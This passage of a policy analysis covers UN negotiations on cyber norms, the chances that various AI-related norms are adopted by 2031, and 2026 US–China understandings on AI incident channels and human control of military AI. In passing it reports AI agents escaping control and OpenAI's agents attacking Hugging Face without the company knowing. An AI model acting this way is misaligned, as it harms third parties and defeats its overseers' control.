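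The suspicion that new norms are a step toward a treaty is fair in Cuba's case. Its delegate called voluntary norms "an intermediary step" and asked for a binding instrument with permanent monitoring, perhaps starting with a roadmap. Portugal and Israel each rejected both additional norms and binding instruments in a single statement. China's request, unlike Cuba's, was for norms, and Armenia specified that any additions should be voluntary and non-binding. Sponsors of an AI norm could reduce the suspicion by stating in the text that it creates no legal obligation, though Cuba would then be less enthusiastic.

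Governments also draw opposite lessons from poor compliance with existing norms. Cuba argues that the growing number of attacks shows voluntary norms are not enough. Ukraine replied that the UN Charter is binding and that Russia breaks it anyway. Israel concluded that states should improve compliance before writing anything new. Ukraine's point is a good answer to the claim that a treaty would succeed where norms have failed, but it counts equally against proposals for another voluntary norm. Israel's condition could postpone new norms forever, since some state will always be breaking the old ones. It is a reasonable argument against a norm that repeats norm (f) for AI attacks, but a much weaker one against a norm that covers new conduct.

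### Who gets to object, and to what

Any state can block a text, and eight states want the same power over procedure. On the first day of the plenary, Burkina Faso, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela said in a joint statement that procedural decisions, like substantive ones, require consensus, according to the United Nations transcript. Their immediate complaint was about the thematic groups, because the chair had used her own authority to appoint four facilitators after months of consultations failed to settle who should run them. The facilitators came from Australia, Egypt, Malaysia and the Netherlands. The eight states distanced themselves from the decision, and Russia said it did not recognize it. Most other speakers welcomed the appointments.

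The chair's move got the groups started, but it cannot get a text adopted. Russia said no facilitator's report is legitimate unless all states approve it. It also wanted all states to agree on the groups' topics, and it wanted discussions to follow the Mechanism's five subjects without singling out issues that interest only a few states. AI is relevant to all five subjects, so this rule would make it hard to hold a session on AI.

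China's position on how to choose topics could undermine its own request to discuss AI guardrails. According to the United Nations transcript of the second meeting, its delegate proposed that countries either agree on the topics for the first thematic group by consensus or each have the right to raise the questions they consider important. The delegate objected to letting the chair choose whatever seemed to have the most support. Consensus would let the United States keep frontier models off the agenda, while the second option would let China raise its guardrails without requiring anyone to respond. China might do better if the chair could pick popular topics, since the African Union Commission and the Pacific Islands Forum also want to discuss AI.

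States have used the same power to exclude outside organizations. The Dutch delegate said that 92 had applied to attend the plenary, that objections from states had kept out 50, and that Russia alone had objected to 43. The EU instead counted 70 applicants, and Britain said that Russia had objected to more than half, although the Dutch figures put the share at 47 percent. The chair talked to all eight objecting governments about their reasons, and none changed its mind.

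Russia said the organizations it blocked made unfounded political accusations about who was behind cyberattacks, or spread propaganda against certain countries. They included the EU's Institute for Security Studies, a cyber law center at the University of Łódź in Poland and two groups based in Estonia. The Polish delegate denied that this described the Łódź center. If Russia's criterion stands, it is a serious problem for AI norms, because checking compliance with most of them requires tracing an attack to its source. The plenary would lose the organizations most willing to name a culprit, and researchers who wanted a seat would have a reason not to name one.

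Western states have also used the veto. Estonia, speaking for the EU, publicly explained the EU's objection to Positive Technologies, a Russian security company that has ties to the FSB security service and has been under EU sanctions since 2023. Canada, Japan and others complained that Russia had not adequately explained its own objections. Russia was disappointed that states had turned down Russian organizations. The EU's objection is easier to defend, but both sides are excluding people who know how attacks work.

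Italy found one way around the vetoes. Its delegate said that its statement on norms drew on contributions from four organizations that Russia had kept out. A friendly government can use an AI laboratory's contributions in the same way, though it may not want to speak for a company it also regulates. No delegate in the July debate named an AI developer among the excluded organizations, so the harm to AI norms is so far mostly potential.

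States still disagree about whether vetoes also apply in the thematic groups. Britain, Canada, Colombia and others say they don't, because the groups meet informally, and Britain pointed out that organizations without accreditation had joined informal talks in May 2024. China, Cuba and Iran want the same rules everywhere. Russia would go further, allowing only accredited organizations to provide briefers, requiring every state to approve each briefing, and barring anyone who speaks in a personal capacity. Because members of the UN's scientific panel on AI serve as individuals, the last rule would prevent a government from bringing one in to explain how quickly open models are catching up.

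### The first thematic group's December meeting

The first thematic group was not due to meet until 7 December 2026, according to UNODA, so at the start of that month it had made no recommendations on AI or anything else.

AI will have to compete with other topics for discussion time. In July, Germany, Japan and South Korea suggested ransomware and attacks on critical infrastructure as topics, and New Zealand and Kiribati wanted to begin with only a few topics. The African Union Commission wanted AI to be one of the first group's priorities. The easiest place to raise AI may be a session on infrastructure, where Switzerland has already asked states to consider malicious use of AI and the poisoning of training data. Delegates could work through a scenario in which an AI agent disables a hospital, and discuss what norms (f) to (h) require of each government involved.

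Even a productive session might produce little written text. The Netherlands wants the facilitators to report to the plenary orally, because negotiating written recommendations would take time from the discussion and burden small delegations most. Germany would add written recommendations if states agreed on them between the meetings. Iran prefers a running text that states revise until they reach consensus. An oral report is more realistic for a first meeting, but states would eventually have to negotiate the wording of any AI norm. The agenda for the next plenary, in 2027, again covers both additional norms and possible binding obligations.

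### From a sentence to a treaty

The table ranks five outcomes by how likely all member states are to accept them by the end of 2031, when the first review conference should be over. The percentages are rough judgments, and several of the outcomes could happen together.

| Outcome | Estimated chance | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A passage on AI threats in an agreed report | 90% | States accepted one in 2025 |
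| Guidance on how an existing norm applies to AI | 45% | States broadened norm (i) the same way in 2025 |
| An AI entry in a finalized checklist | 30% | Wide support, but Iran and Israel have conditions |
| A twelfth norm, about AI | 5% | No norm added since 2015, and likely American opposition |
| A treaty that covers AI in cyber operations | Under 1% | The EU, Israel and the United States oppose new binding rules |

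A passage on threats is nearly certain, at about 90 percent, because it would not oblige any state to do anything. The remaining 10 percent is mostly the risk that procedural disputes prevent any agreed report.

Guidance is the most useful outcome with a good chance of agreement. In July, Vanuatu invited states to affirm that the norms on critical infrastructure cover systems for disaster warning and relief. A similar sentence could affirm that norm (f) applies whether a person or an AI agent carries out the attack. Governments that want implementation first could present this as implementation, and those that want the framework to evolve could present it as progress. Brazil, which believes the norms have lasted because they describe actions rather than technologies, could also accept it. The estimate is below 50 percent because the United States opposed detailed treatment of AI in the previous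 talks, and because a state can withhold agreement even on a harmless sentence to gain something else.

The checklist has more declared supporters than any AI proposal. The EU calls it a living document, South Africa wants the thematic groups to finish it, and the Netherlands wants to turn it into a voluntary form for states to report what they have done. An entry on AI would be easy to add. But Israel wants states to revisit the draft carefully and rewrite it where necessary, and Iran says negotiations on it should run alongside a process for new norms. Iran could withhold its agreement until it gets that process, which many of the checklist's supporters don't want, so the checklist ranks below guidance despite its popularity.

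States have not added a twelfth norm in the eleven years since 2015. Based on that record, Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet, gives a 5/17 chance, or 29 percent, of at least one new norm in the next five years. That estimate covers norms on any subject, and China and Iran alone named six different subjects in July. If there is a one-in-three chance that the new norm would be about AI, which is generous, the figure falls to about 10 percent. US resistance should roughly halve it. Someone who expects a disastrous AI attack to change the US position could reasonably stay at 10 percent, but 30 percent is hard to defend.

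A treaty would face much wider opposition. The EU argues that existing international law is fit for purpose, and the Pacific Islands Forum cautions against moving toward new obligations before states understand the ones they have. France said in July that the governments promoting a new treaty were the first to violate the UN Charter. A majority in the General Assembly could start treaty negotiations without consensus, but it could not make the states with the strongest AI industries sign.

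### The chances of each candidate

None of the candidates has more than about a 2 percent chance of being adopted as a separate norm by 2031. Their chances of being accepted as guidance or checklist entries vary a good deal, and the July statements give some evidence of which ones states would support.

A rule against hidden functions in public AI models has the best chance of agreement, perhaps 25 percent. It can build on Switzerland's request to discuss data poisoning and on the 2021 expert guidance against hidden functions. China also wants common rules for supply chains, but partly to stop what it calls politically motivated fragmentation, which presumably includes Western restrictions on Chinese technology. China might ask for a sentence against excluding foreign suppliers, and the United States would refuse. The rule has a chance only if its sponsors limit it to planting flaws and leave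 out trade.

The chance that all member states would agree to protect data centers under norm (f) is similar, about 25 percent. South Africa and Malawi want the first thematic group to discuss the three infrastructure norms, and that discussion could easily cover the data centers that public services depend on. States would give up little, because each would still decide which of its own infrastructure is critical. They are much less likely to name AI laboratories, which no speaker in the norms debate asked them to protect.

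Member states would probably agree to only part of the proposal on cyber-capable models. Its second sentence, on acting when someone uses a model for attacks from a state's territory, has perhaps a 20 percent chance of being accepted by all of them. Costa Rica, Japan, Switzerland, Ukraine and Vanuatu stressed the duty to act against harm from a state's own territory, and Japan already considers it a legal obligation. Cuba pointed out that developing countries often can't tell when attackers are using their networks, but the draft's phrase "reasonable steps" should accommodate that concern. Russia is a bigger problem. In the July debate, Ukraine accused it of tolerating ransomware gangs, and Russia replied that Ukraine was the world's largest haven for online fraudsters. Any text on this subject would revive that argument, whether or not it mentioned AI.

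The proposal's first sentence, which would delay the release of the strongest open models by 90 days, has about a 2 percent chance of being accepted by all member states. The United States would object to the UN telling developers when to publish. Thailand and India would want proof that the early access was real, which nobody can provide until a program exists.

A time limit on keeping software vulnerabilities secret has less support than statements in favor of responsible disclosure suggest. Albania, Costa Rica and Italy made such statements, and Italy wanted legal protection for researchers who report flaws in good faith. But they were speaking mainly about what researchers, companies and national authorities should do, and none of them mentioned the flaws that intelligence services keep secret. There is perhaps a 15 percent chance that states would accept a checklist entry encouraging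 each government to adopt a procedure for deciding whether to disclose the flaws it holds. A six-month limit has about a 1 percent chance, because the governments holding the most undisclosed flaws would have to agree to it.

Human approval for destructive agents has the weakest support, although the rule would be easy to follow. No government asked for it in the norms debate. Pakistan's call for guardrails on offensive capabilities, earlier the same day, came closest. The rule would also face the old objection that regulating cyberattacks makes them look acceptable. The EU and the Swiss-led group both denied in July that applying the law of armed conflict to cyberspace encourages war there, which suggests that they expect the objection again. A norm that requires an officer's approval before an agent destroys a foreign database is even more open to it, and Cuba, which wants rules against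 the militarization of cyberspace, would probably oppose it. The chance that all member states would agree is around 5 percent. It would be higher if the sponsors opened the text by stating that nothing in it permits an attack that the UN Charter forbids.

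## Could an agreement outside the UN come first?

UN members have only about a 5 percent chance of agreeing by 2031, even as guidance, that a person must approve an AI agent's destructive actions. But on 19 November 2026, in Shenzhen, China, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on something similar for major military operations, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Governments can move first outside the UN, and on human control two of them may already have done so. Such an agreement is less certain to reach the UN afterward. A 2015 pledge between the United States and China never did. An independent commission's idea reached the UN in a weaker form, because states could treat it as an explanation of an existing norm.

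### The 2015 pledge against commercial espionage

On 16 September 2015 President Obama called China's alleged hacking for trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop" (Congressional Research Service, *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*). Nine days later, after talks with Xi at the White House, he announced a "common understanding" that neither government would conduct economic espionage in cyberspace (Business Insurance, 2015).

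The written promise was narrower, in that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its own companies a commercial advantage. It did not rule out spying for national security. The two sides also agreed to respond promptly to each other's requests for help against malicious cyber activity, cooperate on investigations and report back on the results, according to the official text in Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*. A high-level dialogue was supposed to meet twice a year to review how well this worked.

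Seven weeks after the announcement, the G20's leaders adopted nearly the same pledge, that "no country should conduct or support ICT-enabled theft of intellectual property" for competitive advantage. Their version was slightly stricter because it left out "knowingly". The UN's 2021 and 2025 reports added no such norm, and RUSI still presents the pledge as something states could develop into a norm.

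Most of the evidence suggests that China did not keep its promise. RUSI says that Chinese hackers, both state and private, resumed commercial spying after a few months, that Beijing was unable or reluctant to control the private ones, and that Washington did not object. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported a steep fall in break-ins by Chinese groups, but the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The American indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014 may explain it better. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two hackers, whom they linked to China's state security ministry, over a campaign that had continued into that year. The pledge may have prolonged a quiet period, but it is hard to credit it with more.

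### How the "public core" reached the UN

The second case began with the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, not a great power. In November 2017 the commission published a norm that states and private groups should not intentionally and substantially damage "the general availability or integrity of the public core" of the internet, or knowingly allow others to do so. The public core is the shared systems that all internet traffic depends on, such as those that route data and translate website names into numerical addresses.

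The Netherlands, which had funded the commission, promoted the idea in the UN talks. In November 2018 it also became a principle of the Paris Call, a French declaration on cybersecurity that hundreds of governments, companies and NGOs supported. The United States, China and Russia did not sign at the time, though the United States joined in November 2021.

By then the idea was already in two UN reports. In March 2021 the first OEWG's conclusions on norms mentioned "endeavouring to ensure the general availability and integrity of the Internet". In May a group of experts from 25 governments was more specific in its guidance on norm (f), which gave "the technical infrastructure essential to the general availability or integrity of the Internet" as an example of critical infrastructure that serves several countries.

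The two UN reports kept the commission's key phrase but dropped much of its norm. They do not use the term "public core", and they address states rather than private groups. Because the experts put the internet's infrastructure under norm (f), a government that considers its operation lawful can still claim to respect the norm. RUSI dismisses the commission's proposals as "marginal or redundant", which fairly describes what this one added and is probably also why nobody blocked it. Governments give up little by keeping the rule, since intelligence services need a working internet as much as anyone does. Even so, it took three and a half years to get from the commission to the experts' report.

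### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The first opening for an agreement outside the UN came in Beijing in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Bessent said the US and Chinese governments would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* reports that officials feared criminals or terrorists would use Mythos to disrupt markets and the financial system.

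By September the US and China were discussing an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, according to Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), published days before the presidents met in Washington. Bessent said they had talked about AI agents escaping control and about cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48. On 25 September the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). The next exchange was due by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The White House did not name the agencies that would run the channel or the incidents that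 would trigger it.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel can function, each government would need a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and probably assign technical staff. The attack on Hugging Face shows why domestic reporting has to come first. OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended, so if the victim had been Chinese, Beijing might have called before Washington knew anything.

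On 10 November Bessent still described the channel as one the two sides had agreed to set up. He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese state agency Xinhua gave a less specific account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports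 that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. On 20 November Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The guardrails are a surprising concession from a president who resisted new ones in September. China had asked for guardrails in the Global Mechanism in July, and Washington has rejected global rules on AI in every UN body where the subject came up. Washington may therefore find it easier to accept limits in private talks with a rival than from a UN committee. But the 2026 agreements are less substantial than the one that failed in 2015, which had a written promise, a procedure for complaints and a schedule of meetings.

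### Which norm each opening could carry

| Opening | Norm it could help | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen understanding | Human approval for destructive agents | A written text, and a definition of "major" |
| Talks on testing and non-state actors | Norm on cyber-capable models: 90-day release delay | Early access for other countries' defenders |
| Incident channel | Norm on cyber-capable models: duty to act against attacks from a state's territory | Thresholds, and reporting by companies |
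| Groups of like-minded states | Ban on hidden functions in public models; limit on keeping vulnerabilities secret | China and Russia |

The Shenzhen understanding is the closest match to one of the four candidates, but it leaves out most cyber operations. Erasing a port's cargo database is probably not a major military operation, and a civilian spy agency's hacking is not military. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human involvement is enough. Still, neither Washington nor Beijing could now easily argue that human approval is unworkable in principle. If they wrote the understanding down and extended it to operations that delete data or disable systems, the chance that all UN members would accept it as guidance might rise from 5 to about 15 percent, though Russia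 and Cuba could still object.

The candidate norm on cyber-capable models combines a release delay with a duty to act against attacks, and each part suits a different opening. The talks on testing could produce a shared way to tell whether a new model is clearly better at hacking than any already public, which the release delay needs. The aim of keeping such models from criminals also fits the delay. For closed models, this mainly means better security at American laboratories, but for open ones it means limits on publication, which for now would fall mostly on Chinese companies. China's draft export ban would impose some of those limits even without a deal. None of the public accounts mentions giving response teams in other countries access, the provision that would make a delay acceptable to Thailand or India.

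The incident channel would help with a state's duty to act when someone uses a model to launch attacks from its territory, because a government that has received an alert can't claim it didn't know. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent that gains unauthorized access to websites in either country. The channel could also carry urgent warnings about a software flaw, but neither government has a reason to start with a limit on keeping flaws secret.

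Groups of like-minded states are better placed to sponsor the remaining two candidates, the ban on hidden functions and the limit on keeping vulnerabilities secret. *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder* argues that such coalitions are instrumental in setting norms, but expects them to have limited effect while the main AI cyber powers refuse to accept real constraints. In their texts so far, such coalitions have promised little about how their own hackers will use AI. The declaration from Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, which the United States and China both signed, expressed particular concern about AI risks in cybersecurity. Later that month, agencies from 18 countries endorsed guidelines for developers on building AI systems securely. The Pall Mall code covers commercial hacking tools, and the REAIM texts and the American-led Political Declaration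 cover military AI in general.

When these governments speak about state hacking, they usually accuse someone else. Romania, for example, told the July plenary that on 13 July it and other EU members and allies had condemned hacking by groups under Russian control, according to the United Nations transcript. A promise about their own conduct would be more persuasive. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States have all published procedures for deciding whether to disclose vulnerabilities, so they could agree on a six-month limit among themselves. Accepting the limit before China did would be a disadvantage, though their patches would also close some of the flaws China holds.

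Regional organizations could act on AI without the consent of great powers such as the United States or Russia. Thailand said in July that the Southeast Asian group ASEAN had finalized its own checklist for the eleven norms, while the UN's is still a draft. The African Union is also writing guidelines on the norms. Either organization could add an entry on AI, perhaps to state that norm (f) applies when an AI agent carries out the attack.

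### Would other states accept a text they didn't write?

Brazil made the main objection in July, when its delegate said that new norms must be developed inclusively, and therefore in the Global Mechanism, and complained that many outside initiatives were already trying to shape state behavior in areas that belong to the Mechanism. This is a reasonable demand from a state that would have to live with the result. But the eleven norms that Brazil praises came from a group of twenty governments chaired by a Brazilian diplomat, and Cuba still complains about that. Brazil's objection is therefore strongest against a text that outsiders can only accept or reject. The public core idea was not such a text, because every member state could argue over its wording in the OEWG before it went into the report.

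A bargain between the two strongest AI powers would meet more suspicion. In May Bessent said the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI models and "roll those out to the world", and that the Chinese were willing to talk because America was ahead. Even China might hesitate to sponsor an agreement explained that way. Smaller states could also reasonably ask who counts as a "non-state actor", since the term covers universities, private hospitals and security companies. An agreement that kept strong models away from all of them would look much like the technological exclusion Thailand has warned against.

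A channel for talking about incidents does not commit either government to restraint, since each could report every stray agent to its rival and go on hacking it. RUSI's analysis suggests the channel is still worth having, because the UN's confidence-building measures mostly link states that are unlikely to attack each other and give states with serious offensive capabilities no way to deal with each other directly. RUSI also argues that the Cold War rivals negotiated because the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened them, and that cyberattacks have never caused comparable alarm. Mythos and the stray agents of 2026 apparently alarmed the two governments enough to set up a channel, but not enough for either to give anything up.

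Those who favor starting outside the UN can reply that its texts on cyber conduct have rarely run ahead of the great powers. According to RUSI's history, the first expert group, which began in 2004, failed because of American opposition, and the major powers kept espionage off its successors' agenda. The two cases suggest a weaker claim, that the great powers can stop a text but don't have to start it. In 2015 the United States and China led with a pledge on commercial spying and the G20 followed, but the UN didn't take it up, because the subject was spying and the pledge soon looked empty. The idea of protecting the internet's public core reached the UN without the backing of Washington, Beijing or Moscow, although experts from all three accepted the 2021 wording.

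A written agreement between the United States and China, two of the countries most likely to veto a UN text, would make them less likely to do so. But it would not bind Russia, which could block the same wording in the plenary and might be glad to reject a text the other two had settled without it. Trump's November meeting with Xi and Vladimir Putin produced only an agreement to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to WGCU.

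The public core idea succeeded because a middle-sized country took it into the UN and accepted a weaker version under an existing norm. If Washington and Beijing put the Shenzhen understanding in writing, another government could take it to the UN in the same way, by submitting one sentence on human approval as guidance on norm (f). Brazil would be a good choice because this would let every state change the wording inside the Mechanism, as Brazil has asked.
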